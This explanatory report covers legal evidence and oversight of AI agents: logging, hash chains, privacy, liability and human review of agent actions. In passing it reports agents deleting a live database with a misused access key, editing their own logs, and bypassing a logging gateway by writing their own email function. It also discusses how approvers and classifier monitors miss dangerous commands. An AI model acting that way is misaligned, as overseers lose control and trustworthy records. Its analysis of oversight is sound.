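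The data's effect on the verdict is unclear. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs used the same data to argue that the car had failed to warn the driver. Thadani and Siddiqui quote an unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking, who believed that the dispute over access had probably affected the jury significantly. If so, Tesla's failure to find the data may have hurt its case more than the data itself.

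The plaintiffs were fortunate that the police had kept the car's computers. The hacker said Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today. Someone harmed by an agent that runs on a software company's servers has no machine to recover and copy.

A settlement can also keep evidence from the public. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that Tesla confidentially settled another case over a death in California. The family may have received fair compensation, but a trial would have put more of the evidence on record for others with similar claims.

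### Contracts that leave out the records

A business that uses an agent may also be unable to get the agent's records. Clifford Chance, in *Agentic AI: The liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), warns that many companies buy agents under contracts written for ordinary software. Without an explicit clause, a customer may have no right to the agent's logs or decision traces, or to the supplier's help in an investigation. Yet the customer must still explain the agent's behaviour to courts and regulators.

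Suppose a rejected applicant sues the insurer that used a hiring agent. The insurer has the application and the rejection letter, but the software company has the records of the agent's tool calls. If the contract gives the insurer no right to those records, it can truthfully tell the court that it does not have them. The applicant could try to get them from the software company, but whether a court can order the company to hand them over depends on the country's rules on evidence from third parties. The records may also be split among several suppliers. Venable's *Agentic AI Is Here* advises customers to pay attention to audit rights.

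Suppliers have often limited their liability as well. Clifford Chance explains that they typically sell the software "as is", exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap the rest at the fees the customer paid. If the insurer paid 20,000 euros in fees and owed an injured person 200,000, it might recover at most 20,000 from the supplier. The expert group's proposal would have given the insurer a claim against a producer that left out logging, but no such general rule exists. A large insurer can negotiate better terms, but a small business that buys an agent off the shelf usually has to accept the standard ones.

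### When does a log pay for itself?

An example with illustrative figures shows why a company might prefer not to keep a log. Suppose a firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing someone else a loss of 200,000 euros. Without a log, the injured person can prove the case 20% of the time. With a log, this rises to 60%. Now suppose the law changes so that a missing log counts against the firm, making a firm without one liable 90% of the time.

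| The firm's choice | Chance that it is liable after a loss | Expected liability per year |
|---|---|---|
| No log, under ordinary rules | 20% | 400 euros |
| A log | 60% | 1,200 euros |
| No log, if missing logs count against the firm | 90% | 1,800 euros |

Under ordinary rules, keeping a log adds 800 euros a year to the firm's expected liability, before storage costs. If a presumption makes the firm liable 90% of the time when the log is missing, keeping the log saves 600 euros a year, also before storage costs. A weaker presumption can be enough, because if the log costs 100 euros a year, the firm is better off keeping it whenever a missing log would make it liable more than 65% of the time.

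The log also affects how safe the agent is. The expected loss is 2,000 euros a year, so an extra check that costs 1,000 euros and removes the risk is worth buying. A firm without a log would probably not buy it, because the check would save the firm only 400 euros in liability. With a log, the saving would be 1,200 euros, so the firm would probably buy the check.

All this assumes that injured people sue. If only one in ten does, the presumption makes the log worth 60 euros a year to the firm, which is less than the log costs. That is a realistic concern for small losses, because few people would hire a technical expert to recover 4,000 euros.

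Logs can also help companies defend themselves. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports US investigators' finding that a driver who crashed into a house in Texas, killing a woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Such findings usually depend on data from the car and can clear its manufacturer. In the example, even under ordinary rules, a careful firm would save 200 euros a year by keeping a log that showed it was liable for only 10% of losses. Careful firms therefore have a reason to keep logs voluntarily, but the firms whose records would look worst have a reason not to.

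Logs also make an agent's mistakes cheaper to fix, and agents make many small mistakes. If a log saved two hours of staff time on each of 20 minor errors a year, at 40 euros an hour, it would save the firm 1,600 euros, twice the added liability. If it helped only with the rare large loss, it would have to save 80,000 euros each time to make up for that liability. The savings on small errors are probably why many firms keep logs that no law requires.

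However, engineers mostly need recent logs. A firm that deletes its logs after 30 days keeps nearly all the savings on repairs and avoids much of the added liability, because the logs are gone by the time someone discovers the harm in the third month.

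## What must an agent's log contain, and when can it be trusted?

A log that survives long enough to reach court may still be of little use, because it leaves out the fact in dispute or because the other side suspects that someone has changed it. The EU AI Act does not list the fields that an office agent's log must contain, but the refused home insurance claim gives a good idea of what investigators would need.

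### One entry from the claims agent

At call 40 the insurer's agent sends the refusal letter. A reasonably complete entry for that call would have nine fields.

| Field | Entry for call 40 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:43:15 UTC | What had already happened when the agent acted? |
| Run and call | Run 88213, call 40 | Which task was this part of, and are any calls missing? |
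| Authority | Permission to refuse claims of up to 5,000 euros, from the head of claims, 1 September | Who allowed the agent to do this? |
| Versions | Name and version of the language model; claims rules, version 14 | Which software and which rules applied? |
| Input | Policy wording, photo report from call 12, fraud score of 82 from call 31 | What information did the agent have? |
| Tool call | "Send e-mail", with the customer's address and the full letter | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
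| Result | The e-mail service accepted the message | Did the other program do it? |
| Human approval | None; version 14 of the rules did not require it | Did anyone approve this, and did anyone have to? |
| Effect | Letter delivered, claim closed, 0 euros paid | What changed for the customer? |

The log needs separate fields for the tool call, its result and its effect because they can differ. For example, the e-mail service may accept a letter that later bounces. The insurer often cannot know the effect when the call ends, so it should record the effect in a later entry and leave the first entry unchanged.

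The authority field can reveal a mistake that otherwise looks like a normal operation. PocketOS's agent deleted the live database with a valid access key meant for another purpose. A log entry that included the key's purpose would have shown that the purpose did not match the task.

A log of tool calls alone would be incomplete. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats a run as a series of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. It counts calls to the language model and handovers to other agents as steps. If the claims agent asked a second agent to judge the photographs, the log should include that request and the answer.

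An investigator who has the exact input and the same version of the model can also rerun call 40. One rerun proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. But if the agent approves the claim in 19 of 20 reruns, the refusal was probably a fluke. This test works only while the developer keeps the old model available.

### When a full log cannot answer the question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* examines yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company. It argues that a record can be used to answer such a question only if it contains both a label for each event's relevant legal category and the relation on which the answer depends. The label might mark a file as health data, for example. The relation might be which document a summary came from, or whether a permission was still valid when the agent used it.

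Suppose the customer with water damage had attached a hospital letter to explain why nobody was home when the pipe burst. At call 31 the agent forwarded all the attachments to the fraud-score company. A data protection authority wants to know whether the insurer disclosed health data to an outside company. The log shows that the agent sent four files to an approved address, but it does not show that one of them was a medical letter or who owns the address. The paper works through four such questions, which the table adapts to the claim.

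| Question | What a plain log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did health data leave the insurer? | The agent sent four files at call 31 | Labels for the type of data and for the owner of the address |
| Could a supervisor have stopped the refusal? | The agent sent the letter at 10:43:15 | Who had the authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did information from the customer's health policy influence a summary used for the home claim? | One agent opened the health file; another wrote the summary | Whether the summary drew on the file, and a label for the file |
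| Did the agent still have permission to refuse? | The agent used its permission | Whether the head of claims had already withdrawn or narrowed it |

If the AI Act's logging duty, Article 12, applied to this agent, the plain log might well satisfy it. The paper does not argue that Article 12 requires labels or relations. It relies more on Article 14, which requires human oversight to be effective. An insurer cannot use its log to prove that a supervisor could have stopped the refusal if the log contains nothing about supervisors.

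The insurer could log every network connection and every millisecond of delay and still be no closer to knowing whether the summary drew on the health file. The paper predicts that logging more data will bring diminishing returns unless the insurer also adds the missing labels and relations.

The argument is partly true by definition, because it assumes a log that lacks certain information and then shows that nobody can derive the answer from that log. The paper acknowledges that its criterion may be trivial if companies' logs already contain what is needed. It proposes an experiment in which three groups of experts would judge the same cases, one using a plain log, one a log with relations, and one a log with both relations and labels, but it reports no results.

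Courts also have evidence besides the log. For a single refusal, a judge could read the hospital letter and question the head of claims. But a regulator that wants to know how many of last year's 50,000 refusals involved a disclosure of health data cannot read every attachment. Labels and relations are therefore most useful to authorities that supervise many decisions.

Even a log with both may not show whether the model relied on the fraud score, and the agent's own account of its reasons may not settle the question. The log will also be clear but false if the insurer's software mislabels the hospital letter as a plumber's invoice. The paper excludes discrimination and fairness from its argument because they concern patterns across many decisions.

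### Making a record hard to alter

A log is weak evidence if the agent or the insurer could have rewritten it. To protect it from the agent, the insurer keeps the log in storage that the agent cannot write to. The insurer sends every tool call through a separate program, often called a gateway, which writes the log entry and passes the call on. The agent has no password for the storage, so it cannot edit its own history. Some of OpenAI's agents did edit theirs before the Hugging Face breach came to light. The insurer can also choose write-once storage, which prevents even an administrator from changing or deleting entries until a set date. US brokers long had to keep their electronic records this way, and since 2023 the SEC has also accepted systems that record every change.

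A gateway records only what passes through it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending e-mail and so bypasses the e-mail tool the company controls. Unless the insurer also blocks the agent's other routes to the internet, the gateway's log will be secure but incomplete.

The second protection, a hash chain, makes changes to the log visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a very different one. The gateway calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on everything in the log up to that point.

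A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. To get each entry's hash, you add the entry's number to the previous hash, multiply the sum by 37 and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses 000 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Hash | Hash if someone changes 82 to 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fraud score received | 82 | (82 + 0) × 37 = 3,034 | 034 | 404 |
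| 2. Amount claimed | 4,000 | (4,000 + 34) × 37 = 149,258 | 258 | 948 |
| 3. Amount paid | 0 | (0 + 258) × 37 = 9,546 | 546 | 076 |

Suppose the customer complains, and an employee raises the recorded score from 82 to 92 to make the refusal look more justified. Entry 1 no longer matches its hash of 034. If the employee replaces that hash with 404, entry 2 no longer matches its own hash, which was calculated using 034. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch.

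But an employee who controls the whole log can recalculate all three hashes and make the chain consistent again. To detect this, the insurer has to regularly deposit the latest hash with someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If the auditor received 546 in October and the same three entries now end in 076, someone has altered the log. The deposit also reveals whether someone has deleted the last entry, even though the shorter chain is still consistent. The auditor needs only the three digits and doesn't have to see the claim. An employee can still change an entry undetected before its hash is deposited, so hourly deposits give better protection than monthly ones.

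Three digits are far too few for real use. A score of 1,082 would also produce 034, so a forger could find a match in minutes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same result.

None of this proves that the entries were true when the gateway wrote them, or that the log was complete. If the fraud-score company returned 28 and a faulty program recorded 82, the chain will preserve 82. If the agent consulted a second scoring company through a route that bypassed the gateway, the log will have no entry for that call and the call numbering will show no gap. An investigator needs a second record from someone else to check for either problem.

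### Runs that cross several companies

When a claim has passed through several companies' systems, the second record often exists, but the insurer may not control it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March. It points out that another company may hold the logs a supervisor needs.

Even if every company cooperates, their records may lack a shared identifier to match them by. The insurer might file the request for a fraud score under its run number, while the scoring company files it under a customer number. The insurer can solve this by sending the run number with every request and requiring suppliers to store it.

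Differences between clocks can also make the order of events unclear. If the scoring company's clock is two seconds slow, its log may show that it answered before the insurer asked. The companies can establish the order without clocks if each reply includes the hash of the request, because the scoring company could not have known that hash before the request existed. They can also compare hashes of their messages without sharing their full logs. They must agree beforehand on exactly which text to hash, since an extra space would change the result.

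An investigator can detect some breaches only by combining the logs of several agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a financial firm that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the delegation may pass confidential information to the traders. The firm can detect this by monitoring both agents. If the agents belonged to two firms, neither firm would see the whole sequence, and an authority would need access to both logs.

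### Two standards in preparation

Two draft standards cover the logging of AI systems. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes logging in general. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and is meant to help providers comply with the AI Act's logging duty. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out to national standards bodies for comment.

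Neither the international standard nor the European draft appears to be finished as of early December 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still lists the international standard as a project. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the high-risk duties begin.

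Providers get the legal benefit of following a published standard only once the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. For the quality management standard, the only one listed so far, this took about three months, from 12 July to 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. At the same pace, providers could rely on the logging standard from early September 2027.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies may save time by skipping the final vote on an AI standard if the consultation has a positive outcome, and leaving the comments for the next version. If they do this for the logging standard, its first version could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

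The European draft that CEN-CENELEC sent out in May defines the purpose of logging rather narrowly. In it, traceability under Article 12 means that the provider or an authority can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring agent could meet both conditions and still wrongly reject an applicant. The definition does not mention the applicant or anyone else who wants to know whether a particular decision was right.

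The same draft is quite demanding in two other respects. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a provider might have to log that a supervisor never gave approval. And if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a hiring agent, that could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

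The international draft focuses more on engineering. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which reproduces part of the November 2025 version, says an entry can include the time, source, type of event, content and severity. The draft has no separate field for authority, though a company could record this in the content. Logging must make connections between events traceable where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. This partly provides the relations that a plain log lacks.

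Under the same draft, the documentation must specify what the system does when the log's memory is full. An agent that keeps working without a log may leave no record of its most unusual run, but stopping it could leave hundreds of customers waiting. The draft mentions checks against tampering as something logging can include, and requires each organisation to identify its own needs for protecting the log. So a company could probably comply with the draft without using a hash chain.

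VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the information that the draft requires. Much of it concerns errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. These details would have been useful after the PocketOS deletion, which began with a faulty login. They would reveal little about the refused claim, because all 40 calls in that case succeeded. The draft also covers routine operation and human interventions.

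### What storage costs

Storing a log costs little compared with the losses it can help to prove. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a run and each log entry takes 20 kilobytes, or several pages of text, the log for that run takes 4 megabytes.

- One run takes up 200 × 20 kilobytes, or 4 megabytes.
- At 10,000 runs a day, the log grows by 40 gigabytes a day.
- Over six months, or about 183 days, it reaches about 7.3 terabytes.

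At an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 7.3 terabytes of logs for an agent that has completed 1.8 million runs costs about 146 dollars a month. Keeping all the logs for three years, the time an injured person has to sue under the EU's product liability rules, would take about 44 terabytes and cost 880 dollars a month.

Careless design can make the log a hundred times larger. A language model usually receives the history of the run again at each step. If every entry contains a full copy of that history, the first takes up 20 kilobytes, the second 40 and the two-hundredth 4,000. That adds up to 20 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200) kilobytes, or 402 megabytes, per run and more than 700 terabytes over six months. The insurer can avoid this by storing each item once and having later entries refer to it by its hash. Photographs can also enlarge the log, since one 4-megabyte picture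 takes up as much space as an entire run stored this way.

CEN-CENELEC notes that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. The company must also pay for storage and for people or software to search the log. But storage costs alone would rarely justify deleting a log after six months.

### The personal data in the log

Privacy is a much better reason to delete logs. The log of the refused claim contains the customer's address, photographs of their home and a hospital letter. It may name a neighbour who has never dealt with the insurer. If it records how long a supervisor spent on each approval, it is also a form of workplace monitoring. Before the insurer used an agent, much of this information was in separate systems with separate passwords. Now a thief who copied the log would get all of it.

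Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because records that exist to protect people "may themselves constitute forms of surveillance". In their example, someone must be able to audit a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Jenkins and colleagues consider this a question of values as well as engineering, because someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for accountability.

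A US lawsuit showed how quickly a company can lose control of that decision. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, and argued that people who used it to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete.

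The order covered consumer accounts, paid or free, and many businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu customers, or businesses whose contracts required OpenAI to retain nothing. Judge Wang refused to let an individual user intervene in the case. OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company had to keep most of what it had already saved. That November, Judge Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

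The publishers' concern was reasonable. The insurance customer would also want the insurer to stop deleting logs as soon as they complained. But the customer needs only the records of one claim, which the insurer can find by its run number and set aside. The publishers could not identify the relevant chats in advance, so the order covered the conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Well-organised logs make it easier for a court to limit such an order.

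### Redaction, deletion and sealed access

Redaction removes or masks personal details before the gateway stores an entry. It works well for bank account numbers, which have a fixed format, and less well for free text. If software detects 99% of identifying details and a run contains 50 of them, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A person may also be recognisable without a name, such as the owner of the only bakery in a village. Redaction can also destroy evidence. Nobody can assess the water damage from a blacked-out photograph, and an investigator who suspects that the agent refuses more claims from one district needs the postcodes.

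Keeping logs only briefly limits how much a thief or an opposing lawyer can obtain, but it also erases evidence of harm that people discover late. Jenkins and colleagues suggest separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators may need. The insurer could delete the logs of paid claims after 30 days and keep those of refusals until the customer can no longer sue. This is a sensible compromise, but an insurer that wanted to check whether it treated similar claims alike would have only the refusals left to examine. A court can also suspend any deletion schedule, as the order against OpenAI showed.

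Removing an entry breaks the hash chain, but the insurer can store personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the data and leave the hash. If a fraud score is a whole number from 0 to 100, though, anyone with the hash could recover a deleted score by hashing all 101 possible scores and seeing which one matches. To prevent this, the insurer should attach a long random number to the data before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data.

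Sealed access means keeping the full log but encrypting it so that no one person can read it alone. The insurer might require two keys, one held by the claims department and the other by its data protection officer, and record every use. OpenAI took a simpler approach with the chats it had to preserve. It stored them separately and let only a small legal and security team access them. Jenkins and colleagues also recommend selective disclosure, which would let the customer see the agent's run on their own claim and the regulator see thousands of refusals with the names removed.

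Sealing the log protects it from curious employees and some thieves, but not from a court, which can order the insurer to use both keys. It also hinders checks that find wrong refusals before anyone complains. For example, software cannot detect a sudden rise in refusals in one postcode if it cannot read the log. The insurer could leave each claim's postcode, date and result unsealed and open full entries only when a pattern appears, but it would then miss errors that those three fields do not reveal, such as a misread photograph.

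## Does requiring a human overseer reduce harm?

An insurer that searches its logs for unusual refusals will usually find them only after it has sent the refusal letters. Lawmakers who require human oversight hope that a person will catch the mistake sooner. But in experiments, people often accept wrong output from a machine, and the best recent data on agents suggest that someone who approves one action after another misses most of the dangerous ones. An overseer can still reduce harm, but much depends on how many actions they check, what they can see and whether they can change the result.

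### Four forms of oversight

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes an approver, who must consent before the agent takes a consequential action, from an observer, who watches the agent and can intervene. A company can also have someone review the agent's finished work, or limit in advance what the agent may do.

| Form of oversight | How it would work for the refused water damage claim | Main weakness |
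|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A supervisor approves each of the 40 tool calls, including the refusal letter | It is slow, and approving becomes a habit |
| Supervision with power to stop | A supervisor watches many runs on a screen and can halt any of them | The agent can send a letter before anyone reacts |
| Review afterwards | A supervisor reads a sample of last week's refusals | The customer has already had the letter |
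| Limits set in advance | The agent can pay claims but has no permission to refuse them | Someone has to foresee what could go wrong |

Companies can combine these. Safin and Balta describe two ways to bring an approver into a run that is otherwise automatic. A checkpoint is a fixed pause, such as one before every refusal, however confident the agent is. With escalation, the agent decides when to ask for help. Escalation saves time, but an agent that has confidently misread the date of the damage has no reason to ask. An auditor can also verify a checkpoint more easily, because its place in the run is set in advance.

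Human approval does not make an action easier to undo. If a supervisor wrongly approves a payment to a fraudster, the insurer will have as much trouble recovering the money as if the agent had paid it without approval.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official in charge instead of fixing or abandoning the software.

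California's privacy rules exempt decisions that an informed employee makes. This exemption is open to a similar objection, because the business doesn't have to show that the employee catches errors.

In one experiment, wrong AI suggestions made even very experienced radiologists much less accurate at reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real product might not be wrong in 30% of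 cases after a perfect start, so the figures may not carry over to hospitals.

Other people defer much less. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people notice problems that the AI system doesn't flag, which is a large part of supervising an agent.

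Effort and incentives may explain some of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the other studies used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. A claims supervisor is an expert doing real work, but if their manager counts approvals per hour, they have much the same incentive to finish quickly.

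In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A company that lets supervisors approve a refusal with one click but makes them fill in a form to reverse it should therefore expect more approvals. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when output is harder to verify, and a run of 40 tool calls is harder to verify than a single score.

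Overseers can also introduce errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. An overseer corrects 30 of those but wrongly reverses 38 of the 950 correct decisions (4%). The insurer ends up with 58 wrong decisions instead of 50, though customers may still be better off if most of the new errors are payments they were not owed.

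### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents ask for permission so often that their developers can measure how people respond. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to carry out an individual action but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the 97% figure does not prove carelessness. But many users do not want to be asked at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions that can change or delete files.

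Experienced users give the agent more freedom, according to an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The most experienced users did so in more than 40%, though they also interrupted the agent mid-task somewhat more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works, which could be a sensible use of their attention.

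Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous requests by hiring 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check called auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

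Anthropic reports that testers caught six commands that the automated check missed. If human approvers had behaved like these testers, adding one to the check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a very small gain for an arrangement that interrupts people dozens of times a session.

Anthropic sells the product it tested. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic reports how well the automated check caught harmful commands in the experiment, but not how many harmless ones it blocked.

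Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its plans but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

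### Blame without control

If an overseer misses a harmful action, the company can say that a named person approved it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people in this position often take the blame for systems they could barely control. Elish compares them to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

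One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from a tank. The control room had no direct indicator of how much was left, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off pumps that should have kept running. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But engineers had designed the control room, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

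She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at her phone and was partly to blame, but US accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works without help.

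Employers could create the same problem with AI agents. If a company publishes a supervisor's name, as South Korea requires for high-impact AI, but gives that person 20 seconds per case and no power to change the software, customers may blame the wrong person. Amazon attributed the outage involving its Kiro agent to "user error", and that may be right. Elish's argument is still a good reason to ask who gave the engineers and the agent that much access, and who decided that a second person didn't need to check.

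People who expect to be blamed for a mistake may check more carefully, but only if they have the time and power to do so. *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes contractors who graded answers for OpenAI and lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. If a company demands too many reviews, its reviewers may automate them.

### How many actions can people review?

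In a hypothetical example, an insurer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take one person about 83 hours, or more than ten full working days. If tired reviewers catch 60% of the harmful actions, 4 get through each day.

Software could instead rank the actions by risk so that people review only the top 500, which takes about 4 hours. If those 500 include 8 of the 10 harmful actions and the reviewers, who are less tired, catch 90% of them, they stop 7.2 on average. About 3 harmful actions then get through, with a twentieth of the reviewing time.

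| Actions reviewed each day | Harmful actions among them | Share that reviewers catch | Review time | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 60% | 83 hours | 4.0 |
| Riskiest 500 | 8 | 90% | 4 hours | 2.8 |
| Riskiest 500, with a worse ranking | 6 | 90% | 4 hours | 4.6 |
| Riskiest 500, with equally inattentive reviewers | 8 | 60% | 4 hours | 5.2 |
| All 10,000, with reviewers like Anthropic's testers | 10 | 13.6% | 83 hours | 8.6 |

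The selective review stops more harm only if the share of harmful actions that the ranking selects, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch, exceeds 60%. If reviewers catch 90%, the ranking must select more than two-thirds of the harmful actions. Reviewers may be more attentive because about one in 60 of the selected actions is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall, and people find it hard to stay alert for something they almost never see. But the increase in their catch rate from 60% to 90% is an assumption.

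Selective review also interrupts legitimate work less often. If reviewers wrongly stop 1% of harmless actions, they block about 100 a day under full review and about 5 under selective review. But the two harmful actions outside the top 500 might be the worst of all, such as the deletion of a database that the software mistook for test data. A count of harmful actions gives that deletion the same weight as a rude e-mail.

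The insurer would struggle to learn what its ranking misses. If staff also checked 100 random actions a day from the other 9,500, they would have about a 2% chance of picking at least one of the two harmful ones on any given day, and about a 47% chance over 30 days. The reviewer would still have to recognise the action as harmful.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post by a tool developer on a European Commission forum, recommends this kind of ranking and also recommends that the software report its uncertainty. An estimated risk of 0.4 calls for more caution if the true figure could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85 than if it is almost certainly close to 0.4. A commenter replied that companies should also justify an agent's permissions before it starts. If an agent doesn't need to be able to read, export and delete the same data, removing one of those permissions takes no review time.

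### Moving human judgement to an earlier stage

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop that idea into a general account in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They accept that people cannot usefully approve every action of a fast agent, and that reviewing its results afterwards is too late to prevent some harms. They propose that the person responsible make most of the important judgements before the agent starts, and revise them after seeing what it did. For the claims agent, the process would have three stages.

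1. **Specification.** The claims supervisor writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it when the rules run out, and when it must stop and ask. For example, the agent should settle valid claims quickly, may pay up to 1,000 euros, should not hold minor gaps in the paperwork against the customer, and must hand over any claim it wants to refuse.
2. **Operation.** The agent works within these instructions. Training makes it more likely to follow them, and separate software enforces the firm limits and pauses the run when a condition for stopping occurs.
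3. **Inspection.** The supervisor reads completed runs, looks for patterns across them and changes the instructions. People affected by the agent can contribute objections.

An overseer who approves actions one at a time can miss patterns across them. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an agent manages a professor's correspondence and declines meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full calendar, but over a week most refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Someone reviewing each refusal separately might approve them all. The professor would see the problem only by looking at the whole week, and could then tell the agent to give students priority.

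This account also answers part of Elish's criticism, because it assigns different failures to different people. The supervisor is at fault for writing careless instructions or never inspecting the runs, while the provider must answer for a system that could not follow reasonable instructions. Baum and colleagues think a supervisor who did nothing wrong still owes an explanation for harm within their area of responsibility, but does not necessarily deserve blame. In practice, an employer could easily ignore that distinction.

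No one has shown that the approach reduces harm. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and list open questions about how people write such instructions and when inspectors lose concentration. The inspector could become as inattentive as the approver. Companies might also produce detailed instructions and inspection records that change nothing, which Baum and colleagues call "oversight theatre". Their account of responsibility covers one person supervising agents and would need further work to cover an institution, such as an insurer. They also doubt that current systems meet their conditions. They conclude that a company should wait to deploy a high-risk agent if such oversight is necessary and the system cannot support it.

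### Checking each step against the whole run

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes software that checks each of an agent's actions against the organisation's rules before it happens, taking account of everything the agent has already done. Ordinary access controls can stop an agent from sending any e-mail, but most cannot allow e-mail until the agent opens a medical file and block it afterwards.

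1. Before the run, the software confirms that the agent has an owner and a documented purpose, and that nobody has altered it since the company registered it.
2. The agent proposes an action, and the software holds it.
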